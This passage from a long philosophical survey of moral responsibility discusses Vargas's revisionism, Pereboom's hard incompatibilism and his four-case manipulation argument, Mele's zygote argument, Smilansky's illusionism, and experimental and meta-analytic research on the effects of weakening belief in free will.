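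Tom's case also shows a weakness in the test, because the result depends on which situations count as similar. If we hold fixed Ruth's longing for a car, her weeks of planning and the owner's absence, she might take the money in nearly every version of that Friday. She would then lack the capacity to leave it alone, and strong temptation would excuse her. Vargas appeals to the purpose of blame to settle which standards are right, and chooses those that would best cultivate moral agency. Excusing people whenever they felt strongly tempted would let them off in the situations where they most need to learn, though they would probably learn very little from being blamed for whatever they missed on a night like Tom's.

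*Beyond the Moral Influence Theory?* objects that this makes the test superfluous. We can't apply the test until we know whether it does any good to blame people like Ruth, and once we know that, we no longer need to ask what she would have done in other situations. Vargas can reply that his test is like a driving test. Examiners can set the pass mark by asking what would make the roads safer, but they still have to watch people drive. This reply works only if the standards are general and settled in advance, and he is so vague about them that it is hard to tell whether they are.

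### Is blame only a lever?

The moral influence theory, which Moritz Schlick and J. J. C. Smart defended in the twentieth century, is older and simpler. It justifies praise and blame by their influence on behaviour, and someone is responsible, on this view, if praising or blaming them would have good effects. C. A. Campbell objected that punishing a dog for stealing chops may well improve its behaviour, though we don't think the dog is responsible for the theft. The theory also gives no reason to prefer real anger to a convincing performance, and it misdescribes what angry people are doing. People who felt indignant at Klaus Barbie, a Nazi war criminal convicted in 1987, did so because he had tortured children, not because of how he or anyone else would behave in future.

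Vargas has a reply to each objection. The dog isn't responsible, however well it learns, because it can't recognise moral considerations. Real blame involves judging that the other person is a responsible agent, which is why a spiteful guest who draws on the wallpaper deserves it and a toddler doesn't. Indignation at Barbie can be entirely about the past, as long as such feelings generally help people notice and act on what matters morally.

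*Beyond the Moral Influence Theory?* argues that these replies fail because Vargas requires so little of a moral agent. If a dim feeling is enough, rats that free a caged companion seem to qualify, and so do toddlers who hug someone in distress. Another example in the article is Fred, who has racist impulses as a boy. Adults punish him whenever he acts on them, until he comes to find them repugnant. When asked why people of other races should be treated equally, he can only say, "They just should!" In a different society, the same process convinces another man, John, that homosexuality is wicked. Fred was lucky in his teachers, but according to the article, they did not make him a moral agent. Vargas could require more reflection than Fred shows, but then it would be harder to believe that praise and blame produce it.

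Fred does show that blame can instil a correct norm without giving anyone insight into it. But obeying one norm would not be enough for him to pass Vargas's test in general. He would have to respond to considerations that nobody had drilled into him, for example by noticing that the others are leaving a new colleague out. A toddler's hug shows that she can respond to distress, but not yet to a promise or a debt. Vargas's theory and the moral influence theory also differ about imaginary drugs. A drug that made Ruth vomit whenever she thought of stealing would be a success on the moral influence theory because her behaviour would improve. On Vargas's theory it would achieve nothing, because she would be no better at seeing why other people's deposits matter. A drug that did give her this insight would be harder for Vargas to deal with, because he would need a moral principle that his theory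 doesn't supply to explain why nobody should force it on her.

Jefferson (2019), in *Instrumentalism about moral responsibility revisited*, adopts Vargas's idea that the effects of the practice justify it, but drops his independent account of responsible agency. She instead counts someone as a responsible agent if holding them responsible can help them develop and maintain moral agency. Her definition avoids the difficulties about similar situations. It also excludes the dog, because scolding can train a dog but can't make it a moral agent. Toddlers are harder to exclude, since holding them responsible is part of how they become moral agents.

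### What becomes of desert

Vargas wants to keep talk of desert. He argues that a practice of blaming people according to what they deserve for past conduct helps make us better beings, and that this gives us reason to take part in it. Within the practice, Ruth deserves blame because she knowingly took the money.

Desert of this kind isn't basic, because it depends on the good effects of the practice. Michael Moore, the retributivist whom List criticised, says that the good of punishing has nothing to do with preventing crime or holding society together, so he would find that Vargas's theory leaves out what he cares about. The all-knowing judge deals with people after they have died, when they have no agency left to cultivate. Vargas's justification therefore gives the judge no reason to make Ruth worse off than her honest colleague, and Vargas and Pereboom agree on this point.

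They disagree about the owner, who is still alive and furious. Olle Blomberg, reviewing a book in which the two debate each other, explains that Pereboom wants forward-looking considerations to directly justify everyday instances of holding people responsible, while Vargas thinks they need to do so only indirectly, through the practice. *Playing the Game of Praise and Blame* (Cabantangan, 2024) examines the tension between keeping backward-looking norms and justifying them by their effects. Suppose Ruth has repaid the money, changed her ways and moved abroad. The norm still makes her a proper target of resentment, but a hostile letter from the owner would do no good. Sending it would hurt her to no purpose, but if he decides against it for that reason, he is reasoning as Pereboom recommends.

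Vargas can answer that norms work only if people don't recalculate each time. That is plausible for everyday blame, which is quick and usually mild, but much less plausible for prison, because a court has months to consider what a particular sentence would achieve.

Ruth might also complain that the practice uses her to improve other people. *Beyond the Moral Influence Theory?* defends Vargas by arguing that Ruth has lived more safely because earlier blame made her neighbours more honest, so the system serves her ends too and doesn't treat her merely as a means. The article is more critical of his claim that Kantians can adopt the theory as easily as consequentialists. A Kantian who justified blame because it gets more people to do their duty would be treating duty as something to maximise, which most Kantians refuse to do.

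The desire to see wrongdoers suffer may also not make anyone more attentive to moral considerations, since someone in pain may think mostly about the pain. If retribution doesn't have this effect, Vargas could drop it and still call his revision moderate, because he promised to keep only most of the practice. But each part of the practice he dropped would narrow his disagreement with Pereboom.

### Why keep this practice rather than another?

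McCormick thinks the hardest problem for Vargas is what she calls the normativity-anchoring problem. Even if his revised concept preserves what we care about in responsibility, he has to show that we should keep caring about it and acting accordingly. She distinguishes three claims.

1. Psychological: we value agency that responds to moral considerations.
2. Axiological: such agency is valuable.
3. Normative: we should continue to take part in any practice that promotes it.

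The first claim is obviously true, but it doesn't imply the second, because people can value things that have no value. Vargas can't say that the second is intuitively obvious, because he has denied that intuitions about responsibility are good evidence. The third doesn't follow from the second either. The value of this agency gives us some reason to keep praising and blaming, but other practices might promote it too. We could drop praise and blame and reward good conduct, or rely on moral admonition and encouragement, as Pereboom suggests. McCormick concludes that revisionists must show that the value they appeal to can be promoted only by praise and blame.

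This demand seems too strong. A vaccine can be worth giving even if it isn't the only way to prevent a disease, but it has to compare well with the alternatives once we count its side effects. Vargas needs to make a similar comparison, and McCormick doubts that it would support his view, given how unpleasant angry blame can be. Vargas has a better answer about the axiological claim. He can say that he distrusts intuitions about responsibility because of a particular error he has diagnosed in them, and that he has found no similar error in the belief that it is good to notice when other people need help.

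In her dissertation, *Towards a Revisionist Account of Moral Responsibility*, McCormick (2013) argues that revisionists should give special weight to widespread judgements about concrete cases that arouse strong feelings, because such judgements are as trustworthy as the paradigm moral judgements on which the rest of ethics relies. The common verdict that Ruth deserves blame could then count as evidence after all. A sceptic about desert will reply that strong feelings may distort people's judgement. In *What's the Relationship Between the Theory and Practice of Moral Responsibility?*, Argetsinger and Vargas (2022) lend this reply some support. They argue from psychological research on bias that people often ascribe responsibility because of factors that no theory of responsibility treats as relevant.

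Argetsinger and Vargas conclude, much as McCormick does, that a theory must either stay closer to actual practice than most theories appear to, or find a foundation for responsibility outside that practice. They think nearly every theory departs from practice, so ordinary compatibilists need such a foundation too.

Vargas had already developed his own new foundation in *Constitutive Instrumentalism and the Fragility of Responsibility* (2021), where he argues that human beings are social creatures who need responsibility practices to secure particular goods of cooperative life. These practices work partly through costly signalling, in which people show that they are good partners for cooperation by doing something they would not otherwise bother to do. When the owner confronts Ruth, he risks a scene and loses a bookkeeper, and his customers can see that he takes their deposits seriously. Basing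 responsibility on cooperation helps with McCormick's problem, since people can't easily do without cooperation. The signalling account may even favour blame over gentle encouragement, which requires little sacrifice and so signals less. But it also makes Ruth's suffering useful for what it shows other people about the owner, which is even further from what retributivists mean by desert.

Vargas's rewritten chapter in the second edition of *Four Views on Free Will* (Fischer, Kane and colleagues 2024) combines the two justifications. According to Blomberg's summary, Vargas asks what roles our talk of free will actually plays and then which human abilities could fill them. His answer is roughly Fischer's guidance control. He defends the practice because it both secures the long-term benefits of cooperation and cultivates a valuable form of agency. The 2025 publications that PhilPeople lists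 for him are on Latin American and Latinx philosophy instead.

A justification of this kind can stop holding if conditions change. Vargas said in 2013 that his grounds for rejecting scepticism about responsibility were not permanent, and he argued in 2021 that in some conditions the practice stops working as it normally does. For instance, blame might do little for cooperation if people mostly blamed strangers they would never have to deal with. Vargas would then have to recommend a different practice. He would have to do so even now if Pereboom is right that people can teach one another to behave well without supposing that anyone deserves to suffer.

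## Hard incompatibilism: giving up basic desert

Pereboom thinks people can do this, and that they should, because nobody has the kind of free will that would make Ruth deserve to suffer for the theft. He calls his view hard incompatibilism. In his book *Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*, he argues for it by ruling out one account of free will after another (summarised in Caruso 2014).

Pereboom argues that if earlier events determined Ruth's choice, she deserves no more blame than someone whose choice a manipulator had determined. In his view, she wouldn't deserve blame for an undetermined choice either. If only events caused it, the disappearing-agent objection applies, and if nothing caused it, she had no control over it. The remaining possibility is that she caused it herself, as an agent, but we can't reconcile agent-causes with our best physical theories. In 2001 Pereboom held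 that agent-causation was at least possible. McKenna (2017) notes in *Manipulation Arguments, Basic Desert, and Moral Responsibility* that by 2014 Pereboom allowed that the idea might turn out to be empty. This change hardly affects his argument, which requires only that we have no good reason to believe in agent-causes.

Pereboom agrees with Frankfurt that a person can be responsible for a choice without having had an alternative, so his objection to determined choices isn't that they rule out alternatives. He designed his own version of Frankfurt's example to avoid the dilemma about how Black knows what Ruth will decide. In it, Joe is thinking of claiming a tax deduction that he knows is illegal. He could decide against it only for moral reasons, and only if he first paid closer attention to them, which he can do at any time. If he paid them that attention, a device in his brain would detect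 it and make him cheat. He never does, and he cheats without the device intervening.

Nothing determined Joe's choice, since at each moment he could still have started to pay attention. In a sense, paying attention would also have let him avoid blame, because the device would then have taken over. But he had no idea of this, so Pereboom thinks it can't explain why he is to blame. If Joe is still to blame, determinism must excuse people for some reason other than removing their alternatives. Pereboom's reason is that people whose actions are determined are not the source of what they do.

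### A regress that needs no physics

Galen Strawson, P. F. Strawson's son, reaches a similar conclusion without mentioning determinism, neurons or the laws of nature. His argument, applied to Ruth, runs as follows.

1. Ruth did what she did because of the way she is.
2. To be ultimately responsible for what she did, she must be ultimately responsible for the way she is, at least in the mental respects that led to the theft.
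3. To be responsible for that, she must have chosen to be that way.
4. She would have made that choice because of the way she was before, so she must be responsible for that too, and so on.

Nobody can have made an infinite series of such choices, so nobody is ultimately responsible for anything. Kane stops a similar regress with undetermined choices. Galen Strawson answers that if an undetermined event changed Ruth's character, the change was a matter of luck. An immaterial soul would not be ultimately responsible either, since it too would choose as it did because of the way it was. He thinks the power that desert requires is impossible, not just missing from the actual world.

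McKenna (2014), in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, objects that such a requirement only expresses what incompatibilists already believe. A compatibilist thinks that Ruth can be responsible for misusing her capacities without being responsible for having them, and the regress gives him no reason to change his mind. Pereboom accepts something close to the requirement but treats it as a conclusion he has to argue for. His argument is about a murderer called Professor Plum.

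### Professor Plum in four cases

Manipulation arguments describe someone who meets the compatibilist's conditions for responsibility only because somebody else has arranged it. In Richard Taylor's 1963 version, a physiologist presses buttons to give a man any volition the physiologist chooses, including the volition to shoot a passer-by. Taylor called the man a puppet. Modern compatibilists can agree, because a puppet has none of the capacities they require for responsibility, whereas Plum has all of them.

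*In defence of the Four-Case Argument* (Matheson, 2015) sets out the four cases as Pereboom gave them in 2001. In each case, Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons. He doesn't act out of character or on an irresistible desire. He wants to be moved by the desire he acts on, as Frankfurt requires. His deliberation is moderately reasons-responsive, so he would have spared White in some situations where his reasons were different. He can also regulate his behaviour by moral reasons, as Wallace requires, and usually does so when his selfish reasons are weak. Factors beyond his control determine his decision in every case, and the cases differ only in what those factors are.

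| Case | What makes Plum reason selfishly enough to kill |
|---|---|
| 1 | The neuroscientists who created him control his mental states from moment to moment, using something like radio |
| 2 | The neuroscientists who created him programmed how he would weigh reasons, but can't control him directly |
| 3 | His family and community trained him strictly when he was too young to resist |
| 4 | He had an ordinary upbringing in a world where physical determinism is true |

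Pereboom expects us to excuse Plum in Case 1. A delay between the interference and the murder shouldn't matter, so we should excuse him in Case 2 as well. The strict training in Case 3 is a slower and more familiar sort of programming, so we should excuse him there too. In Case 4, ordinary causes do what the training did. Pereboom concludes that the best explanation for excusing Plum in the first three cases is that his decision resulted from a deterministic process that began with factors beyond his control. That is equally true in Case 4, and it would also be true of Ruth.

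An obvious difference is that nobody manipulates Plum in Case 4. William Lycan suggested that we object to one person being another's puppet. Pereboom replies with a further case, in which a machine that came together by accident does the neuroscientists' work. If we still excuse Plum, other people's intentions can't be the reason. Matheson thinks the argument works only because of this case. Without it, a critic such as Matt King can say that we excuse Plum because someone has manipulated him, and that we can't infer anything from our reaction about people who haven't been manipulated.

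Replacing the manipulator with a machine meets King's objection, but it removes only the manipulator's intentions. The machine still takes over Plum's brain from outside, and a compatibilist may think this takeover is what excuses him.

### Why Pereboom changed the first case

Demetriou (2010) develops an objection of this kind in *The Soft-Line Solution to Pereboom's Four-Case Argument*. A soft-line reply accepts that Plum is not responsible in Case 1 but denies that the same goes for Case 4. Demetriou points out that the neuroscientists are supposed to produce Plum's every state, while Plum is supposed to regulate his own behaviour. If his own thoughts are enough to produce his later thoughts, the neuroscientists do little more than pass messages along, and we have no reason to excuse him. If the neuroscientists override his thoughts, each of his states has a separate outside cause, and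 none of them causes the next, just as the frames of a film follow a sensible order without causing one another.

Demetriou concludes that this second Plum is not an agent while the manipulation lasts, even if his experiences are exactly like a normal person's. In Case 4, Plum's earlier thoughts do cause his later ones, so we can excuse him in Case 1 and still blame him in Case 4.

To avoid this objection, Pereboom rewrote Case 1 in his 2014 book, and he has since added details. The neuroscientists now press a button once, just before Plum starts to deliberate, which makes Plum more selfish. They know that he will decide to kill White as a result, and he would not have done so otherwise. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom compares the effect to that of bad news or a disgusting smell. A bad smell can make people judge others more harshly, but they remain agents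 who do their own reasoning.

He also wants to show that the neuroscientists don't give Plum an irresistible desire. Suppose they induce 15 units of "egoistic strength", the least that will guarantee the murder in the circumstances. If a good journal had just accepted one of Plum's papers, guaranteeing the murder would have taken 16 units, and with only 15 he would have spared White. So Plum meets Fischer and Ravizza's test, because in a slightly different situation the same kind of deliberation would have led him to do the right thing.

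Matheson, himself a compatibilist, thinks Pereboom replaced a strong case with a weak one. In the new case, Plum is often selfish without intervention, and a poster telling him to "just do it" might have had the same effect as the button. We wouldn't excuse a murderer because he had seen a poster. Matheson would rather repair the original case. In his version, after their first intervention, the neuroscientists monitor Plum's thoughts and add only what each thought needs to produce the next, like a friend who keeps badgering us to do something we have agreed to do. The first intervention interrupts whatever Plum was thinking, but so would the sound of a breaking window, and that wouldn't stop him from being an agent.

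This probably saves Plum's agency. But the comparison with a friend also works against Matheson, because someone who commits a murder after a friend badgers them is still to blame. Matheson reports that he nevertheless can't bring himself to hold this Plum responsible. Demetriou could answer that Matheson is still picturing the neuroscientists as in charge.

In his *Review of Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life, by Derk Pereboom*, Fischer calls Pereboom's scepticism "very plausible, and even deeply attractive", but resists the argument for it. According to Pereboom, Fischer says that Plum in Case 1 has not made the mechanism behind his decision his own, but that Plum in Case 2 may be responsible, because the designers acted only at the beginning of his life, much as God does in Leibniz's theology.

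Pereboom answers with the new Case 1. Fischer will say that a man who behaves badly after hearing that his team has lost is still acting on his own reasoning. Fischer should then say the same about Plum, or admit that any passing influence can take responsibility away. This is a good answer to Fischer, but it weakens the argument's starting point, because we do blame the disappointed fan. Pereboom sees that Fischer may now decide that Plum is responsible. Pereboom can only repeat that the neuroscientists worked out exactly what would guarantee the murder and then supplied it.

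### From the ordinary case back to the first

McKenna thinks soft-line replies only postpone the problem, since an incompatibilist can keep adjusting Plum until he meets whatever condition the compatibilist proposes. He recommends a hard-line reply, which denies, even for Case 1, that Plum is clearly not responsible. The reply starts from Case 4, where Plum is an ordinary adult who had a normal moral upbringing and can feel remorse, gratitude and resentment. Someone who is undecided about determinism should say that it is an open question whether he is responsible. But if there is no relevant difference between the cases, as Pereboom claims, it must also be an open question in Cases 3, 2 and 1.

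Pereboom replies that there are two ways of being undecided. Someone who is sure that no further thought could settle the question will take the same attitude to Case 1, but someone who is still inquiring should welcome a comparison with Case 1, which is clearer.

McKenna agrees that Case 1 should carry some weight, but he thinks real lives should count for more. His example is Ann, who learned not to waste her life from a parent's slow death during her childhood. She didn't choose to learn this, but she regards it as a source of her freedom, and most people would hold her responsible for living as she does. McKenna argues that we should trust such judgements more than our reactions to Plum, because the concept of responsibility developed among people like Ann rather than people whom neuroscientists control by radio. He later added that experiences like Ann's change people's personalities,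 whereas the neuroscientists keep Plum's personality as it is. If being shaped from outside excused people, Ann should therefore seem to have a better excuse than Plum.

Pereboom admits that cases like Ann's count against him, but says that we can celebrate her achievements without thinking that she deserves praise. Ann is also a convenient example for McKenna, since nobody gets hurt if we give her too much credit. Many people are less sure that Robert Harris, the murderer whose family abused him, deserves blame.

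McKenna concedes that Plum's case is a reason to be an incompatibilist, though not a conclusive one, and Pereboom says that a compatibilist who doesn't share his reaction to it isn't being irrational. But compatibilists who believe in basic desert need more than this. Showing that it isn't clear that Plum lacks responsibility is enough to block Pereboom's argument, but to justify making Plum suffer, they would need to show that he is responsible.

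### Ernie's zygote

Mele's zygote argument uses a much more remote manipulator. Diana is a goddess in a deterministic universe, and she wants a certain event to happen in thirty years' time. She knows the laws of nature and the state of the world, and she works out how to assemble a zygote that will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about. Ernie grows up normally, and thirty years later he does what she intended. The argument is short:

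1. Because of the way Diana made his zygote, Ernie is not responsible for what he does.
2. Ernie does not differ in any relevant way from a person who grows from an ordinary zygote in a deterministic universe.
3. So nobody in a deterministic universe is responsible for what they do.

Diana never touches Ernie's brain, so Demetriou's objection doesn't apply to his case. His earlier thoughts cause his later ones, as everyone's do, and he has a normal childhood in which to make his deliberation his own. The second premise is therefore easier to defend than Pereboom's claim that Case 1 is relevantly like Case 4.

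The first premise, though, is harder to believe. McKenna thinks compatibilists can simply say that Ernie acts freely, which they would hesitate to say about Plum in Case 1. Mele takes neither side, since he is agnostic about compatibilism. The two arguments have opposite weaknesses, because the more a manipulator interferes, the more readily we excuse the victim, but the more easily a compatibilist can explain why without mentioning determinism.

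### Why people excuse manipulated agents

Pereboom's explanation is partly a claim about psychology, and researchers have tested it. Chandra Sripada (2012) used statistical modelling to find which beliefs about a manipulated man explained people's judgement that he was unfree. The beliefs that explained it concerned damage to his mind, such as false information or desires at odds with his deeper values, rather than his lack of ultimate control. Adam Feltz (2013) put the four cases to people in two experiments, and the general pattern of their answers did not fit Pereboom's predictions.

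In seven experiments published in 2017, Dylan Murray and Tania Lombrozo confirmed that people hold a manipulated person less responsible, then varied the story to isolate the cause. Judgments of responsibility fell most when the manipulator bypassed the person's mental states. Murray and Lombrozo suggest that people consider how much the outcome depended on the manipulated person.

Nahmias raised a related worry. Manipulators tend to be determined to get their way, so if Plum had been kinder, the neuroscientists would presumably have made him more selfish. In Case 4, by contrast, kindness might have saved White. Pereboom answers by stipulating that the equipment can't produce more than 15 units, so White would have lived in Case 1 too if Plum had been kinder.

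The stipulation deals with the worry in theory, though readers may not keep it in mind. None of these findings shows that Plum deserves blame, since people can excuse someone for a bad reason even when a good one exists. But Pereboom claims that determination by outside factors best explains our reaction, and compatibilists can draw several other explanations from the experiments.

### What goes and what stays

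Sommers (2009), in *More Work for Hard Incompatibilism*, thinks his fellow sceptics would have more to do even if the Plum cases convinced everyone. Their arguments depend on the principle that nobody deserves blame for the results of processes that began with factors beyond their control. We accept this principle because it seems intuitively right, but it implies that Hitler never deserved blame for anything. That seems intuitively wrong, which counts against the principle. Sommers asks whether the principle or the belief that Hitler deserved blame is harder to give up, fits better with our other beliefs, is more useful, and is harder to explain away. The consequences of living without desert are therefore evidence about whether to accept Pereboom's conclusion, as well as a practical question once we accept it.

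Pereboom argues that we would lose less than people fear. Ruth, for example, can still deliberate. She only has to believe that she doesn't yet know what she will decide and that thinking about it will make a difference, and she can believe both even if she thinks her choice is determined.

Moral judgement is harder to save. In *Free Will Skepticism and Obligation Skepticism*, her comments on the book, Dana Nelkin presses Pereboom on moral obligation. If "ought" implies "can", and determinism means that Ruth could not have left the money alone, it seems false that she ought to have done so. Pereboom accepts this. He thinks people can be blameworthy without alternatives, but agrees that they can't be obligated to do what they are unable to do.

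He therefore separates two uses of "ought". It is unfair to tell Ruth that she ought not to have taken the money that Friday if we mean that she was morally required not to take it. We can still tell her that she ought not to do such things, meaning that honesty would be better and that we recommend it to her. Hearing this may help to make her honest.

Hard incompatibilists can also still call acts wrong. Pereboom imagines a psychopath whose disorder made him unable to avoid deceiving someone. Perhaps he had no obligation to be honest, but the deception was still wrong. On Pereboom's account, an act is wrong when it is so much worse than the other options that someone in the right position would be justified in protesting against it. The justification for protesting is mainly forward-looking and rests on protection, reconciliation and moral formation.

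This order of explanation is odd. The owner would say that he protests because Ruth's theft was wrong, but Pereboom can't say this, since he defines wrongness in terms of when protest is justified. He accepts this implication. He also accepts that his view is a form of consequentialism and may require some revision of ordinary morality, although he counts respect for people's rights among the good consequences.

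Nelkin also asks what would happen to friendship, which seems to consist partly of obligations. For example, if Ruth's friend is in desperate need, Ruth ought to help. Pereboom replies that Ruth can commit herself to helping, and that her friend can protest if Ruth seems likely to break that commitment. That covers most of what we want from friends. But her friend might reasonably want to say that Ruth owed her help, and on Pereboom's view that would be a mistake.

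### Protest instead of resentment

Pereboom used to recommend replacing resentment with sadness and disappointment. The owner would tell Ruth that what she had done saddened him, and she would feel sorrow and regret instead of guilt that she thought she deserved. But a sad owner may seem to have given up on being treated fairly. In *Wrongdoing and the Moral Emotions*, Pereboom (2021) proposes a more assertive stance, moral protest. The owner can confront Ruth, tell her that she has wronged him and his customers, and insist that she repay them and change her ways, all without supposing that she deserves to suffer.

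The abstract of Pereboom's *Wrongdoing and the Moral Emotions* lists moral reform and reconciliation as the goals of moral protest. To forgive is then to give up one's protest. According to the book's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Pereboom needs a new account of forgiveness because many philosophers think forgiving means overcoming resentment or some other hard feeling, and he thinks we should not have felt the resentment in the first place. For people who remain dangerous, he defends measures modelled on quarantine.

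Victims may feel that this fails them. When a customer who has lost her savings resents Ruth, she is insisting that she counts for something, not trying to improve Ruth, and telling her that her anger rests on a mistake about desert seems insulting. Protest can also express that she counts, because it is made on her behalf and aims to protect her. But if Ruth has died, nobody can reform her or be reconciled with her, and the customer may still be angry. Pereboom could say, correctly, that protest still helps to protect others and shows the customer that people are on her side, but neither is quite what she is angry about.

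This objection is strongest when victims want only recognition. When they want Ruth to suffer, it depends on the claim that a victim's wish gives us a reason to hurt someone, which Pereboom disputes. He can accept that the wish is understandable, and that the customer has a right to be repaid, without agreeing that anyone should make Ruth suffer.

### How much does Pereboom eliminate?

Pereboom's central claim in both his 2001 and 2014 books is that we probably lack the free will that basic desert requires. He also keeps wrongness, blame and forgiveness, so he may not sound like an eliminativist. *Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency and Meaning in Life*, a review of the 2014 book, rejects a suggestion that his view had softened since 2001, with good reason given that the central claim is unchanged.

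Pereboom is an eliminativist about basic desert, and about free will if we define it as the control that basic desert requires. He rejects resentment and indignation because they presuppose that wrongdoers deserve to suffer. He also rejects any moral demand that a person could not have met. But when he says that blame is a kind of protest, or that "ought" can be a recommendation, he is changing a concept and keeping the word, as Vargas does.

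Pereboom and Vargas could therefore agree on much of what the owner should say to Ruth. But if the owner adds that she deserves it, Pereboom would object that she will take this as a claim about basic desert, and that both philosophers think such a claim would be false.

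## Illusionism: whether a false belief in free will should be kept

Saul Smilansky, a philosopher at the University of Haifa, also thinks the owner is wrong about Ruth's powers, but he would prefer that the owner not be told. *The Reality of Free Will* (Smilansky 2024) argues that nobody has libertarian free will, but that the distinctions compatibilists draw still matter morally. It adds that most people's false belief in libertarian free will protects their moral behaviour and their sense of their own worth. Smilansky calls this position illusionism.

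### Partly a compatibilist

Smilansky illustrates responsibility without libertarian free will with a junior manager who keeps parking in spaces meant for disabled colleagues. He understands the rule and is under no compulsion. If a disabled colleague asks him to move and he replies that determinism made him the sort of person who parks there, he is being hypocritical, because nothing is stopping him from moving the car. Smilansky thinks it is fair to blame him and, after repeated warnings, to fine him heavily.

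Smilansky is much less comfortable about long prison sentences. Suppose an offender meets every condition compatibilists set, but factors beyond his control made him someone who would commit the crime. Prison takes the best years of his life and leaves him unable to be happy afterwards. Smilansky says that such a person is in a trap, and that we are responsible for it because we run a system of punishment knowing it will ruin some people in this way. He therefore thinks the punishment can be partly just and still do the offender a serious injustice.

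An early reviewer called this combination "double-think", a charge Smilansky was still answering in 2025. But the combination is consistent if different kinds of desert have different requirements, as *Free Will, Fundamental Dualism, and the Centrality Of Illusion* proposes. On that view, the manager could deserve a fine for what he knowingly did, even though nobody could deserve a ruined life without libertarian free will. It is harder to say what follows for Ruth, whose theft calls for more than a parking fine but perhaps not for years in prison.

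### What the false belief is supposed to do

Smilansky uses "illusion" to mean a false belief that people have some motive to hold on to, as in wishful thinking. Skeptic Ink's *Free will illusionism* quotes him as saying that he does not want to induce such beliefs, because people already have them. He claims that these beliefs do more good than harm and that we ought to maintain them. These claims need separate arguments, since a belief can do good without anyone having a duty, or even a right, to protect it from criticism.

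Smilansky (2024), in *Free Will Denialism as a Dangerous Gamble*, gives several reasons to think that belief in free will does good. One is that it helps people resist temptation. If Ruth had been sure on Friday morning that nobody could justly blame her afterwards, she would have had one less reason to leave the money alone. Smilansky argues that we can't sensibly tell people that it is important to behave well and also that every failure will turn out to be excusable.

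The belief also protects innocent people. Smilansky thinks the idea that people should suffer only for what they freely did is one of humanity's greatest moral achievements, perhaps the greatest. The prophet Ezekiel had to argue against punishing sons for their fathers' sins. If sceptics are right, everyone is innocent in the deepest sense, so innocence no longer distinguishes Ruth from her honest colleague. Officials who want results might then be more willing to sacrifice the colleague.

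Smilansky also fears for gratitude and self-respect. He imagines a mother who brings up her children through decades of poverty and sacrifice. He thinks that if her efforts were the inevitable result of things beyond her control, her children can be glad of those efforts, as someone is glad to have a fast car, but can't really give her credit for them.

This last reason seems the weakest. The mother made her sacrifices for her children's sake, which a fast car can't do, and gratitude may need nothing more. Pereboom can answer the worry about temptation by pointing out that Ruth would still have faced dismissal, protest and a demand for the money. The worry about innocence is more serious, because officials might find it easier to punish the colleague, even if sceptical philosophers would never approve.

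A compatibilist might say that compatibilist free will is real, and that people could keep all these benefits by believing in it. Smilansky doubts that people who gave up libertarian beliefs would settle on compatibilism. He says that philosophy teachers find it hard to convince students of compatibilism, and that students who give up libertarian beliefs typically deny free will and responsibility altogether. This evidence is informal, and he doesn't suggest that the students then behave any worse.

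### Why he thinks we should maintain it

Smilansky's case for keeping the belief in free will is mainly an argument from risk. He finds no society, past or present, that has not held people responsible, and he thinks the belief is central to human nature. Since nobody knows what would happen to a society that gave it up, he calls the attempt a gamble. He doesn't have to prove that widespread disbelief would be disastrous, only that there is a serious danger it would be.

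He would first try less drastic measures, such as reforming cruel practices that sceptics and their opponents both condemn, and giving moderate forms of compatibilism another chance. Where these are not enough, he thinks we must maintain the illusion or at least passively tolerate it. He believes the illusion is already under threat. Well-known scientists announce that there is no free will, popular books spread the message, and scepticism has begun to affect penal policy in some western European countries.

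These arguments conflict, because a belief too deep in human nature for people to lose wouldn't need protecting from a popular book that argues against it. Smilansky says that the belief is both basic and in some ways fragile. That is possible, but Calvinism is a difficult case for him. Calvinists believed in predestination, which he takes to rule out free will, yet they had strict codes and held one another strongly accountable. He concludes that they never really absorbed their official doctrine. But if a society can teach such a doctrine openly without becoming lax, denying free will in public may be less dangerous than he thinks.

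Anyone who argues from risk also has to count the harm that people do now because they believe in desert. Avoiding a gamble is sensible when the present situation is tolerable, but sceptics think it is intolerable to make people suffer in prison when they don't deserve to.

### Experiments that weaken belief in free will

Psychologists have tried to measure the effects of disbelief by temporarily weakening people's belief in free will. In 2008 Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler gave some participants a passage by the biologist Francis Crick arguing against free will, and gave others a passage from the same book that did not mention it. In a second experiment, participants read and thought about statements for or against free will. In both experiments, participants who read the case against free will reported a weaker belief in it and were more willing to cheat on a test. Vohs and Schooler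 suggested that disbelief may offer "the ultimate excuse to behave as one likes", which is very close to Smilansky's worry about temptation.

Roy Baumeister and colleagues reported in 2009 that similar material made people less helpful and more aggressive. Others reported more prejudice, more conformity and less gratitude. In 2014 Azim Shariff and colleagues reported a fall in support for retributive punishment, an effect sceptics had hoped for.

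Other researchers then had trouble repeating these results. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, which repeated many published psychology experiments, found no significant effect on cheating. In 2017 Andrew Monroe and colleagues found no effect on moral behaviour, blame or punishment. In 2020 Thomas Nadelhoffer and colleagues reported that it was hard even to shift people's belief in free will reliably, and that the link between this belief and cheating looked tenuous.

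Oliver Genschow, Emiel Cracco and colleagues published a meta-analysis of the evidence in 2022. Schooler was a co-author, so the team is very unlikely to have been biased against his original finding. They looked for experiments that had tried to change healthy adults' belief in free will or determinism, searching the literature from January 2008 to July 2019 and asking researchers for unpublished data. From 3,739 records and 110 unpublished experiments, they kept 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished.

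Across 119 experiments, the material lowered belief in free will by 0.29 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35), a unit based on how much people normally differ from one another. This means that a randomly chosen person who had seen the material would have a weaker belief than one from the comparison group about 58 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. Some comparison groups had read arguments for free will, which exaggerates the effect. Against neutral material, the shift was only 0.18. Belief in determinism rose by 0.17. The shift in belief in free will was smaller in unpublished experiments (0.23) than in published ones (0.51), but still clear.

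The results for behaviour and attitudes were much less clear. A positive number in the table means that people showed more of the behaviour after reading the case against free will.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average effect | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antisocial behaviour and attitudes, including cheating, prejudice and refusing help | 23 | 0.33 | 0.11 to 0.55 |
| Cheating alone | 8 | 0.39 | −0.12 to 0.91 |
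| Conformity | 6 | 0.26 | −0.16 to 0.68 |
| Punishment | 9 | −0.15 | −0.36 to 0.07 |

Only the interval for antisocial behaviour in general excludes zero, and even that result is doubtful, because small experiments tended to find effects more often than large ones did. We would expect this pattern if researchers and journals published mostly positive results, since a small experiment reaches statistical significance only when its effect is large. When Genschow's team corrected for the pattern, every average in the table fell to zero.

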